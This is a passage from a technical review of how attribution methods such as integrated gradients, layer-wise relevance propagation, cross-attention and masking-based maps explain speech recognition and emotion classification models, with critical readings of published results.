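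They also proved that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that alternative paths keep the method's other properties, including completeness.

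If x is a waveform and the baseline x′ is silence, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the recording is silent, so a pause always scores zero, even if an emotion classifier relied on it. The path from x′ to x is the same recording played at every volume from zero up to the original. If the differentiated function first scales every recording to a standard volume, its output is constant along that path and the scores add up to zero. A normalised spectrogram with a baseline of average energy avoids both problems, since a pause then differs from the baseline.

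### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output instead of measuring slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for images. The target score becomes the relevance of the output unit, and the method passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

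Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to unit j, zⱼ is the total input to unit j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and a total input of 4, made up of 3, 2 and −1 from three units below. Those three units receive relevances of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2.

The shares again add up to 0.8. Under this conservation rule, each layer has the same total relevance, so the input scores add up to the output. The rule holds exactly only if ε is negligible and the units have no bias, a constant that a unit adds to its input. The network in the example of the shouts has a bias. It computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and at (1, 1) the second term is zero, so the output comes entirely from the constant. The basic rule therefore gives both shouts zero, as gradient × input does. Shrikumar and colleagues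 report that the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor, apart from adjustments for numerical stability.

DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline. The shouts lower 1 − x₁ − x₂ from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) changes by only −1. DeepLIFT therefore counts each unit of change as half, and each shout scores one half after a single backward pass. However, Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different scores from both LRP and DeepLIFT. Scores from these two methods therefore depend partly on how the network is wired, a problem that integrated gradients avoids.

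LRP needs a rule for every type of operation in the model. Attention layers are awkward because they multiply two computed quantities, the attention weights and the vectors they apply to. One widely used rule gives half the relevance to each. Early versions for transformers, the type of network Whisper uses, also left out the blocks between the attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) wrote rules for 47 elementary operations, which covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures, including Whisper, without model-specific code. LRP can now run on Whisper, but its accuracy there is unknown because they tested faithfulness only on image and text models.

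*Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) was an early application of attribution to speech. The recogniser, DeepSpeech, describes each frame with 26 coefficients that summarise its spectrum, and assigns the frame a letter using a 19-frame window centred on it. On 360 clips, LRP placed most of the relevance on the ten lowest coefficients, plain gradients highlighted the lowest and some of the highest, and sampled Shapley values were spread evenly. Markert and colleagues preferred LRP because it was fast and detailed, but they could not determine which map was right because nobody knew which coefficients the network had used.

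### Turning a map into a curve

All these methods score every cell of the input, so plotting a curve over time requires pooling the cells. In DeepSpeech, even the time axis is ambiguous, because each frame contributes to up to 19 letters. Markert and colleagues describe one sum of everything that influenced the letter at frame i, and another of everything frame i contributed to any letter. Only the second places a score at the frame that contributed it. Their main illustrations use the first, so the evidence behind a peak may lie up to nine frames away.

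The method of pooling over frequency also affects how frames rank. Suppose one frame has one cell scoring 0.9 and 79 scoring 0, while another has 80 cells scoring 0.02. Averaging ranks the second frame higher (0.020 against 0.011), but taking the maximum ranks the first higher (0.9 against 0.02).

Papi, Fucci and colleagues compared the options in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, using SPES maps for an English recogniser. They pooled each map into 40-millisecond steps and ran the deletion test on whole frames.

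| Pooling over frequency | Pooling over time | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | 53.03 |
| maximum | average | 55.18 |
| maximum | maximum | 57.04 |

The likely reason is that high scores were concentrated in narrow bands, typically below 2,000 Hz, and averaging dilutes them. However, a single noisy cell can raise the maximum for an entire frame. Taking the maximum also breaks completeness. For integrated gradients or LRP, a plain sum keeps the total correct, but positive and negative cells in the same frame then cancel.

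### Why cross-attention looks like a map of frames

A recogniser with a decoder seems to make all this unnecessary. For each token, every attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) compares a vector q from the decoder with a vector kₜ for each encoded time step, and turns the results into weights:

aₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then passes on the weighted sum Σ aₜvₜ, where vₜ is a third vector, the value, computed from the same time step. Transcription thus produces a curve over time for each token, layer and head at no extra cost. The curves usually advance through the recording as the words do, and developers use them to timestamp words.

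Attention weights apply to encoded vectors, each of which can contain information from other frames. Palaskar and Metze (2018), in *Acoustic-to-Word Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trained a recogniser that writes whole words and found that its attention typically fell on a few frames near the end of each word. Their explanation is that the encoder gathers the whole word into one vector. Treating these weights as an attribution would wrongly imply that the model ignored the rest of the word.

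*The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme case. The Conformer is a common speech encoder that combines attention with convolution, a filter that slides along the audio. In 12 of 13 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the encoder reversed the order of the recording, so the cross-attention ran from the end to the beginning. The models still produced usable transcripts, though with more errors.

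Gradients avoid this problem because the chain rule carries them back through the encoder to the input. Schmitt and colleagues took the gradient of each token's log-probability at each input frame, used the length of that vector as the frame's score, and searched for the best alignment of tokens with frames. Word boundaries were off by an average of 56 milliseconds in a normal model and 72 in a reversed one, compared with 83 for a CTC aligner with the same vocabulary. Adding a CTC objective during training, as many developers do, prevented the reversal. This objective forces the encoder's output to follow the order of the words, but it does not stop neighbouring time steps from mixing.

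Attention weights have two further problems, even when read only as scores for the encoded vectors. A head can give a large weight to a value vector close to zero, which then adds almost nothing to the head's output. The weights also sum to 1 for every token, even one the decoder could have predicted from the preceding text, so they cannot show when the audio hardly mattered.

### How much of the relevance attention captures

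Papi and colleagues measured how closely cross-attention matches attribution by masking. Their base model, with 125 million parameters, transcribes English. Two larger models, with 474 and 878 million, transcribe and translate English and Italian. All three have Conformer encoders trained with CTC objectives, so the encoders are unlikely to reverse the time order of the audio. The test recordings were European Parliament speeches, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

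They used SPES to make two reference maps for each token. One masks the spectrogram and therefore covers the whole model. The other masks the encoder's output vectors, so mixing inside the encoder cannot affect it. They then calculated the correlation between attention and each map over all tokens and time steps. For the base model, with the heads averaged, the results were:

| Decoder layer | Correlation with input map | Correlation with encoder-output map |
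|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.602 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.745 |
| 6 | 0.588 | 0.693 |
| all six averaged | 0.577 | 0.752 |

No single head exceeded 0.521, so averaging the heads of a late layer, or of all layers, is a better way to use attention. In the larger models, the best correlations with the input map ranged from 0.49 to 0.64, depending on the language and task. The higher values in the right-hand column suggest that mixing in the encoder causes part of the mismatch. Some of the difference may instead come from pooling, which only the input map needs.

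Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the input relevance map that a linear function of the attention map accounts for. For the base model, 0.588 squared is about 0.35, so attention accounts for about a third of the variation. In the larger models it accounts for between 24% and 41%. Papi and colleagues incorrectly read the unsquared correlations as percentages and conclude that attention captures about half of the input relevance.

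The figure of a third depends partly on how it is measured. Random error in the SPES maps lowers the correlation, so attention could be closer to the true relevance than the measured correlation. But any map that places each token near its spoken word will correlate with SPES to some extent, and Papi and colleagues do not report the correlation for a simple forced alignment. The pooling method also affects the result. On the development recordings, the same attention, averaged over all layers, had a correlation of 0.459 with average pooling and 0.572 with maximum pooling.

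The deletion test on the base model avoids the problem of interpreting correlations:

| Map used to rank what to remove | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| SPES, pooled to time only | 52.9 |
| SPES, full time-frequency map | 91.3 |

Attention scores 11.7 points below the SPES map that has the same time steps. Its much larger gap to the other SPES map, which scores 91.3, is weak evidence about attention, because the two SPES maps are also far apart. Removing the top 5% of frames destroys a few words completely, while removing the top 5% of cells can damage the decisive frequencies in many words at once. There is no score for frames removed at random, so it is unclear how much better than chance attention's 41.2 is.

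Attention has the advantage of being much faster to compute than SPES maps. For the base model, producing the transcripts and attention weights took about 2.5 minutes on one graphics card, while the SPES maps took about 27 hours. For the larger models, the transcripts and attention weights took 3 to 6.5 minutes, and the SPES maps took three to eight days.

### LEAF-X: an attempt to repair attention

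Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, try to keep most of that speed while making the scores more faithful. Their method, LEAF-X, first replaces the plain average over heads with one that favours focused heads. For T time steps, a head's entropy H and weight w are

H = −Σ aₜ log aₜ, w = (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ)

where τ is a setting. With 100 time steps and τ = 1, a head that puts all its attention on one step has a weight of 1. A head that spreads it evenly over ten steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that spreads it over all 100 has a weight of 0.

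LEAF-X then combines the layers by rollout, which traces attention through successive layers by multiplying their weights. If a vector places half its attention weight on step 7, and step 7 placed 40% of its weight on step 3 in the previous layer, that path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to step 3. *Interpreting Pretrained Speech Models for Automatic Speech Assessment of Voice Disorders* (2024) describes a similar technique for tracing a classifier's decision back to regions of a spectrogram.

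Two optional steps use the model's output to adjust the weighting. Gradient modulation multiplies each attention weight a by |∂ log p / ∂a|, which shrinks weights that have little effect on the token's probability p. Layer ablation switches off the cross-attention in one layer at a time and gives more weight to layers where this makes the token less likely.

The design has two weak points. First, a head can be focused without being relevant. Some heads put much of their attention on the first or last time step regardless of the token, and entropy weighting gives these heads more weight, so only the optional steps can correct for them. Second, and more importantly, the published algorithm starts from cross-attention and converts encoder steps directly to clock time without undoing the mixing in the encoder.

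The tests ran Whisper-large-v3 on audiobooks and ran Canary-Qwen-2.5B, a speech encoder joined to a language model, on TED talks. Each cell below gives the Whisper result first. SaCo is Ranjan and colleagues' name for a gradient-weighted form of rollout.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with the spoken word (higher) | Sparsity (higher) | Infidelity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
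| Raw attention | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
| SaCo | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

Sparsity is the share of the total score held by the top-ranked frames, and infidelity is the mismatch between the scores and how much the output changes when the input is randomly disturbed.

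Ranjan and colleagues report 32% better faithfulness and 35–39% stronger "locality/sparsity". Neither figure is reliable enough to repeat. They base the deletion metric on the drop in a token's log-probability when the top-ranked frames are masked. If the map is faithful, masking those frames should cause a large drop, so higher values should be better, yet they treat lower values as better. They may have reversed the scale, but their definition does not include that step.

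The normalisation is also unclear. They apply min-max scaling to each metric across the compared methods, which would normally put the lowest method at 0 and the highest at 1. But the deletion scores on Whisper run from 0.45 to 0.72, so the scaling must have used other bounds, which they do not give. A percentage improvement in these scores can't be interpreted without a known zero point.

The 35–39% figure matches the gain over integrated gradients in sparsity alone, and entropy weighting favours sparse maps by design. The gain in overlap with the spoken word is 20–23%. No single comparison in the tables gives 32%. LEAF-X has no advantage in overlap over SaCo, the strongest alternative. It leads SaCo by 0.06 in deletion on Whisper, but results vary between runs by an estimated 0.03 to 0.07.

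Comparing LEAF-X with reduced versions of itself is more useful, though it depends on the same metrics. Removing entropy weighting raises the deletion score on Whisper from 0.45 to 0.57, almost the level of raw attention, while removing layer ablation raises it only to 0.48. Ablation also takes the most compute of any step, since it needs an extra run per layer for each token, so most users could leave it out.

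### Access, cost and time resolution

| Method | Access needed | Computation | Finest time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | outputs only | from a few runs to over 20,000 | any chosen segment |
| Gradients | weights | one run and one backward pass per target | one sample or frame |
| LRP | weights, and a rule for every operation | one run and one backward pass per target | one sample or frame |
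| Integrated gradients | weights | usually 20 to 300 backward passes per target | one sample or frame |
| Cross-attention | the decoder's attention weights | none beyond transcription | one encoder step, 20 milliseconds in Whisper |

For a full transcript, gradient methods and masking are closer in compute than they seem. Gradients need a separate backward pass for each token, so integrated gradients with 100 steps takes 3,000 passes for a 30-token sentence. One run on masked audio can score all 30 tokens, because a decoder given the finished transcript computes every token's probability at once.

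Cross-attention is good enough for finding roughly when a word was spoken, or for choosing which tokens to examine more closely. It can't show that a sound counted against a token, and an emotion classifier without a decoder has no cross-attention. Integrated gradients on the spectrogram is the better starting point for explaining a particular output when the weights are available. It works on models with or without a decoder, its scores have a sign, and checking their total can reveal a faulty calculation. A correct total doesn't show that the right frames received the credit, so it is worth masking the few highest-scoring segments afterwards to see whether the output changes.

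## Speech recognition: evidence in the sound and in the preceding text

SPES makes two maps for each token a recogniser outputs, one for the sound and one for the preceding text. The sound map is easier to check because phoneticians have long known which parts of the signal distinguish one speech sound from another.

### Vowels, fricatives and plosives

Fucci and colleagues made this check in *Echoes of Phonetics*, using SPES maps for an English recogniser. Their recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of read American English that includes the start and end time of every phoneme. Seven speakers read each of 450 sentences, and the analysis covers only the 2,191 of these 3,150 recordings that the recogniser transcribed without an error. For each word, they kept only the 3% of spectrogram cells with the highest scores.

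They took two measurements. Time coverage is the share of a phoneme's frames that contain at least one kept cell. Spectral match is how often a kept cell falls on a frequency that phoneticians consider characteristic of the sound. In a vowel, these frequencies are the formants, bands of energy produced by resonances of the throat and mouth and numbered from the lowest up. In a fricative such as *s* or *f*, where air hisses through a narrow gap, the characteristic frequency is the one with the most energy. In a plosive such as *t* or *b*, where the speaker blocks the air and then releases it, the characteristic frequency is the strongest one at the start of the release.

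| Characteristic frequency | Spectral match, men | Spectral match, women |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels, first formant | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Vowels, second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Vowels, third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Vowels, fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| *sh* | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| *s* | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| *f* | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| *t* | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| *k* | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| *p* | 22.1% | 22.0% |

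Time coverage of vowels was close to 100%, and the kept cells fell mostly on the first two formants, which largely determine the vowel a listener hears. The match was best for open vowels. In men, it was about 97% for both formants of the vowel in "cat", compared with 55% for the vowel in "boot".

The sharp, hissing fricatives (*s*, *z*, *sh* and the middle consonant of "measure") had higher coverage than the average word. Most of the softer fricatives, such as *f* and *v*, had lower coverage. Their energy is spread over a wide range of frequencies, so they have no clear peak to match. For plosives, the release had a median coverage of 100%, and the often silent closure before it had lower coverage.

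The first formant matched less often in women's speech, and Fucci and colleagues suggest that the model captures men's vowels better. The measurement could also produce this gap, because the harmonics of a higher voice are further apart and the estimated formant can fall between two of them, where there is little energy.

In the earlier paper that introduced SPES, Fucci and colleagues compared two words that differ in a single sound, averaging the maps for 143 occurrences of "so" and 46 of "no". Both averages have peaks near 500 and 1,200 Hz, which fit the vowel that the words share. Scores above 4,000 Hz, where *s* has most of its energy, are high only for "so". The map for "no" has a prominent peak near 300 Hz, where *n* produces a low murmur.

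### Why a sensible map can still be wrong

These results show that the maps are plausible, meaning that they highlight what a phonetician would highlight. A map is faithful only if the recogniser used the highlighted cells, and a comparison with phonetics can't establish that because a map could match for other reasons.

Loudness is the most obvious one. SPES masks a patch by setting it to the average energy of the recording, so masking changes loud patches a lot and patches near the average very little. Vowels are generally louder than consonants, open vowels louder than close ones, *s* louder than *f*, and the release of a plosive louder than its closure. The first two formants are usually stronger than the third and fourth. A picture of the loudest cells in each word would therefore show much the same pattern as the table, without containing any information about the model. "So" and "no"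 don't rule out loudness, because the peaks that distinguish them are also where the two consonants have most of their energy.

Some of the percentages also mean little without a chance level. The 3% of cells that are kept are chosen from the map of the whole recording, so they could all fall within one word. If that word lasts 0.3 seconds in a three-second recording, they cover 30% of its cells, and a match of 29% for the fourth formant could be chance. Time coverage is even easier to reach by chance, because a frame counts if just one of its 80 cells is kept. If the kept cells were scattered at random over the whole map, 1 − 0.97⁸⁰, or 91%, of frames would contain at least one. In real maps, high scores cluster together, which lowers the chance level by an unknown amount.

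SPES does have separate support from the deletion test, in which its maps far outperformed those from two other masking methods. Neither comparison method was a simple energy map, which would be a useful control for both results. The restriction to perfect transcripts also limits what the results can show about recognition mistakes, because maps of wrongly recognised words may look different.

### Scoring the earlier tokens

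SPES scores the preceding text in separate runs that erase each earlier token with a 40% probability. When Fucci and colleagues masked sound and text in the same runs, the deletion score on their validation recordings was 83.7 at best, compared with about 94.5 for separate runs. Masking both at once blurs the sound map because the effect of a missing token also counts towards whichever sound patches are masked in that run.

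The deletion test removes only sound, so it barely tests the text map. With separate runs, raising the chance of erasing a token from 10% to 90% changed the score by less than 0.1. The evidence for the text maps is that they look reasonable.

The highest scores usually go to the token just before the one under study and to the marker that starts every transcript. The marker is always the same, so it gives no evidence for one word over another. Language models often put a lot of attention on the first position, whatever token is there. Erasing the marker may therefore disrupt the computation without removing any evidence, so a reader can reasonably ignore its score.

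Tokens further back sometimes score highest, and these cases are more informative. In English transcripts, a token further back scored highest for 40.5% of closing brackets, and it was usually the opening bracket. The same was true for 29.1% of question marks, where the token was most often "what". In translations from English into German, a token further back scored highest for 87.6% of closing brackets and 29.3% of uses of "zu". For "zu", that token was most often "um", which begins the German construction for "in order to".

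Some tokens had sound maps with high scores scattered everywhere. Fucci and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, the average of ((s − m)/d)⁴ over all the scores s in a map, where m is their mean and d their standard deviation. A few very high scores on a flat background give a high kurtosis. Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, full words generally had the highest kurtosis. The five tokens with the lowest kurtosis included punctuation marks, the marker that ends the transcript, and "years".

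Their explanation is that the recogniser predicts these tokens mainly from the preceding text. The end marker follows a full stop or similar mark, and "years" often follows a number. Standardising the scores would then produce the scatter. If masking the sound barely affects a token, the differences between cells are mostly noise from the random masks, and standardising stretches that noise to the same spread as a real signal.

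But evidence that is spread out would also give a scattered map. Pauses and rising pitch help a listener tell where a comma or question mark belongs, and a rise in pitch can extend over several words. The size of the divergences before standardising would help to distinguish the two cases, because they would be tiny if the sound hardly mattered.

### Which source mattered more?

SPES standardises each map separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then rescales both together. Comparing the final scores across the two maps can be misleading, as a small invented example shows.

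Suppose four patches of sound and four earlier tokens have these scores for the token "heat":

| Part | Average divergence | Standardised | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound patches 1 and 2 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Sound patches 3 and 4 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tokens 1, 2 and 3 | 0.01 | −0.58 | 0.15 |
| Token 4 | 0.05 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

Masking any patch had at least 40 times the effect of erasing any token, yet token 4 has the highest final score. Multiplying or dividing all four token scores by 100 would not change the last column.

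The final scores depend on the shape of each map and its number of parts. In a map with n parts, no standardised score can exceed √(n − 1). With five earlier tokens the limit is 2, while a spectrogram with thousands of cells can contain scores of 5 or 10. When the model predicts a word near the start of a transcript, a single decisive token may therefore score below the best patches of sound because there are so few tokens. For the first word, the text map contains only the start marker, so its standard deviation is zero and the standardised score is undefined.

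Standardising has a legitimate purpose. It stops a few tokens with large divergences from dominating when someone averages the maps of a whole sentence, and on the validation recordings it raised the average deletion score from 89.5 to 92.0.Finding out whether the sound or the text mattered more overall requires a measurement that covers both sources at once. *Dr. SHAP-AV* does this for sound and video of the lips by computing Shapley values over the features of both together for each written token. With sound and preceding text as the only two players, exact Shapley values take just four runs. Suppose the log-probability of "heat" is:

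- −0.1 with both sources
- −0.5 with the sound alone
- −3.0 with the preceding text alone
- −8.0 with neither

The sound adds 7.5 if it comes first and 2.9 if it comes second, which averages to 5.2. The text adds 5.0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, which averages to 2.7. The two averages sum to 7.9, the full difference between having both sources and having neither. Each source adds less when it comes second, which shows that the sources overlap. The text alone makes "heat" far more likely, but adds little once the sound is there. As with any masking, the result depends on what replaces the missing sound and text.

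### How much a word depends on its own sound

A related measure keeps its absolute size and covers one word at a time. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, silence the stretch of audio in which a word occurs and keep the preceding text fixed. For a word with K tokens, the contribution of its own sound is

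C = (1/K) Σ [ log p(token | earlier text, full audio) − log p(token | earlier text, edited audio) ]

The exponential of C is the factor by which the word's sound raised its probability, averaged over its tokens. A factor of 1 means silencing the word made no difference. Sailor and colleagues call a contribution high if the factor is above 2.

They tested six models, from Whisper to the 24-billion-parameter Voxtral Small, on talks, meetings and audiobooks. Depending on the model, 33% to 49% of correctly recognised words had a low contribution. The effect of the edit was well localised, as 69.8% of the silenced words and phrases passed the threshold, compared with 1.3% of words at least two positions away.

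The measure also agreed with the models' free transcriptions of the edited audio. Among correctly recognised words and phrases, 76–83% of the fifth with the lowest contribution were still in the new transcript, compared with about 1% of the fifth with the highest. This agreement is partly expected, because a word that remains probable without its sound will usually remain in the transcript.

The model may have used a word's sound even when the sound's measured contribution is low. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if a one-token word still has a probability above 0.5 after silencing, its factor must be below 2, however clearly the speaker pronounced it. In the "heat" example, the same sound would count as a low contribution if the preceding text were a better guide to the word. Neighbouring sounds can also help the model recover a silenced word, because the mouth starts to form a sound before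 the previous one has ended. The 33–49% are words that the model could largely have recovered without their own audio.

The share of low-contribution words had almost no rank correlation with word error rate (0.03) across the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average error rate, 5.2%, but one of the highest shares of low-contribution words, 43.7%. A recogniser that uses context well can be very accurate on ordinary sentences. The risk of error is greater when a speaker says something unexpected, and an average error rate can hide this.

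### Why this word and not that one

Conti and colleagues explain why a recogniser wrote "heat" rather than "heap" by masking the spectrogram, as SPES does. They replace the divergence with the relative score, which is the drop in the written word's share of the two words' combined probability.

They tested this contrastive attribution on translating phrases such as "I was curious" into languages that mark the speaker's gender. The test set contains the masculine and feminine forms of each gendered word. In the main experiment, on French, they used 975 words for which the model had produced one of the two forms, and removed the highest-scoring spectrogram cells step by step.

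Coverage is the share of cases in which the model still writes either form, and flip rate is the share of those cases in which it switches to the other gender's form. If a map isolates the evidence for gender, coverage should stay high while the flip rate rises, because the model should still recognise "curious" but change its ending.

Coverage was still above 30% after removing 20% of the cells ranked by the relative score. It fell below 20% after removing only 2% ranked by the difference score, the usual choice in work on text, so those maps mostly highlighted what the model needed to produce the word at all. Removing the top 5% of cells by the relative score switched more than 70% of the remaining feminine words to masculine. The share of masculine words that switched to feminine levelled off at about 30%.

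The 70% is weaker evidence than it seems. If the model writes the masculine form whenever it is unsure, removing almost any information about the voice could turn feminine words into masculine ones. Flips from masculine to feminine are harder to explain this way, and they were less common. Removing the same number of randomly chosen cells would show how much of the effect depends on the map.

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model has such a default. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had only the preceding text. The masculine form then received on average 74–81% of the probability shared by the two forms, depending on the target language. Restoring the sound often reversed this preference. In one Italian example, the decoder alone gave the masculine "diventato" ("become") 85%, while the full model gave the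 feminine "diventata" 99%.

They also used the contrastive maps to locate the evidence for gender in the recording. Masking between 1% and 20% of the highest-scoring cells changed the gender in 37–47% of cases, across three target languages and two types of model. In those cases, the scores were highest in the range of the first two formants, not the voice's pitch. Pitch may still have contributed, because nearly all the successful masks included some cells from its range.

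For the more accurate type of model, "I" was the top-scoring word in 36–46% of the changed cases, compared with 25–33% of all cases. "I" has no gender in English, but it refers to the speaker, and the speaker's voice is audible in it. Conti and colleagues conclude that the model uses the word to connect the adjective with the voice. Their conclusion is more convincing because "I" is very short and the scoring method favours long words, giving each word the highest score of any cell within it. The other type of model relied on this much less, with words that refer to the speaker, including "I", scoring highest in only 15–20% of its changed cases.

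### Words that nobody said

Recognisers sometimes write fluent text that has no basis in the recording. The contribution measure of Sailor and colleagues does not cover these invented words, because it starts from the correct transcript and an invented word has no stretch of audio to silence. Comparing the evidence from sound and text seems a natural way to detect them, since they should depend little on the audio.

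Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, use attention instead. For each attention head, they divide the attention on the sound by the attention on the sound and the previously written tokens together:

AudioRatio = A(sound) / [A(sound) + A(earlier tokens)]

They average this ratio over the transcript and train a simple classifier on the values from about 1,000 heads. The table compares the classifier with the better of two measures of the model's confidence. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.03 on the parliamentary speeches and 0.2 on the phone calls.

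| Model and recordings | AudioRatio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-3B, parliamentary speeches | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, parliamentary speeches | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Voxtral-3B, phone calls | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, phone calls | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The classifiers learned from parliamentary speeches and lost their advantage on phone calls. Other classifiers from the same study, trained on transcription with several attention measures, were little better than guessing on translation. The labels are also approximate. An automatic rule labeled transcripts as invented based on errors and changes of meaning, and it found only 44% of the cases that human annotators had marked.

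The results do not show that invented text comes with less attention to the sound. The classifier can give any head a positive or negative weight, so it may be detecting a more complicated pattern. In one example from Waldendorf and colleagues, a head's attention returns to the beginning of the audio and stays there instead of moving to the text. Attention is also only a rough guide to what a model used, and the method classifies whole transcripts, so it cannot identify the invented word.

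*Self-Improvement for Audio Large Language Model using Unlabeled Speech* (Wang, Chen and Xu, 2025) scores each token by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, as in LEAF-X, and calculating the share of the total that falls on the written instruction, such as a command to transcribe. In Qwen2-Audio, that share was larger for wrong tokens than for correct ones, in both clean and noisy recordings. Wrong tokens include mishearings, which have a basis in the sound, so a high share is a warning of an error but doesn't identify its type.

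An invented word can even have strong support from the audio. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, silenced numbers in recordings from public test sets, as in "we also had 50 international US experts". The highest-scoring open models sometimes wrote the missing number anyway. Their measure of the audio's influence, called audio lift, compares the original recording with complete silence:

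lift = [ log p(words | audio) − log p(words | silence) ] / number of characters

If a number is inaudible but its lift is positive, something else in the recording made it more likely. Lebryk and colleagues attribute this to cues such as the speaker's voice and the acoustics, which the models have learned to associate with the test set and its transcripts. In a balance between sound and text, these cues would count as evidence from the sound, so the number would look well supported.

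Masking one stretch at a time can expose such a case. If silencing the moment where the word should be has no effect, but silencing the rest of the recording makes the word much less likely, the recogniser did not get the word from the sound at that moment. The test requires a time for the suspect word, and the recogniser's timestamp may be unreliable for a word that was never spoken.

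## Emotion recognition: what was said and how it was said

Silencing a word removes both its meaning and its tone. If a speaker says "I hate waiting" in a furious voice, and silencing "hate" lowers a classifier's probability of "angry" by 0.4, the drop could come from losing the meaning or the tone. Gradients and relevance propagation have the same problem, because they also assign scores to positions in the audio. Separating the two effects requires changing either the meaning or the tone while keeping the other fixed.

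### Altering the voice instead of silencing it

Besides silencing words, one at a time or in random combinations with LIME, Pastor and colleagues alter the whole recording. They shift the pitch, change the speed, or add noise or reverberation, and average the effect over t altered versions x̃ of the recording x:

r = (1/t) Σ [ P(class | x) − P(class | x̃) ]

They tested the method on 3,793 English voice commands, 1,441 Italian ones and 942 utterances from IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional dialogues between actors. They used a wav2vec 2.0 classifier for each English task and XLS-R, a related multilingual model, for Italian.

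Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how faithful the word scores are. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the class probability as more of the top-scoring words are silenced, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top-scoring words remain, so lower is better. Each cell lists comprehensiveness first.

| Word scores | English commands (action) | Italian commands | Emotion |
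|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.623 / 0.161 | 0.693 / 0.158 | 0.507 / 0.310 |
| LIME | 0.638 / 0.165 | 0.723 / 0.139 | 0.484 / 0.264 |
| Random | 0.299 / 0.483 | 0.325 / 0.558 | 0.274 / 0.454 |

Both methods clearly beat random scores, though by a smaller margin for emotion than for commands. This may be because a command often depends on one or two words, while a tone of voice can run through the whole utterance. The evaluation measures work by silencing words, as the scoring methods do, and Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that the test is therefore not independent of the method.

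The pitch and speed scores had no such test and call for caution. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", raising the pitch lowered the probability of "location = bedroom" by 0.33 on average. Pitch has no bearing on which room the speaker means, so the alteration must have made the word harder to recognise or produced a voice unlike those in the training data. A pitch score of 0.33 for "angry" could arise in the same way, so it shows only that the classifier is sensitive to the alteration, not that it uses pitch as a sign of anger.

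Changing the speed can also remove words. When the same command was played at about twice its normal speed, the probability of "action = increase" fell sharply, and Pastor and colleagues suspect that the opening words had become unintelligible. Other alterations are more selective. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on spoken questions, in which researchers filtered out the higher frequencies to keep the melody of speech without its words, and flattened pitch and loudness to keep the words without the melody.

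Pastor and colleagues also leave out everything between the words, assuming it does not affect the classification. That assumption is reasonable for commands, but in emotional speech a sigh, a laugh or a long pause may be the main evidence, and a map restricted to words would assign it no score.

### Crossing words with voices

A cleaner test combines each set of words with each voice. In an invented example, a classifier gives these probabilities of "happy" to four recordings by the same speaker:

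| | Happy voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Happy words | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Neutral words | 0.3 | 0.1 |

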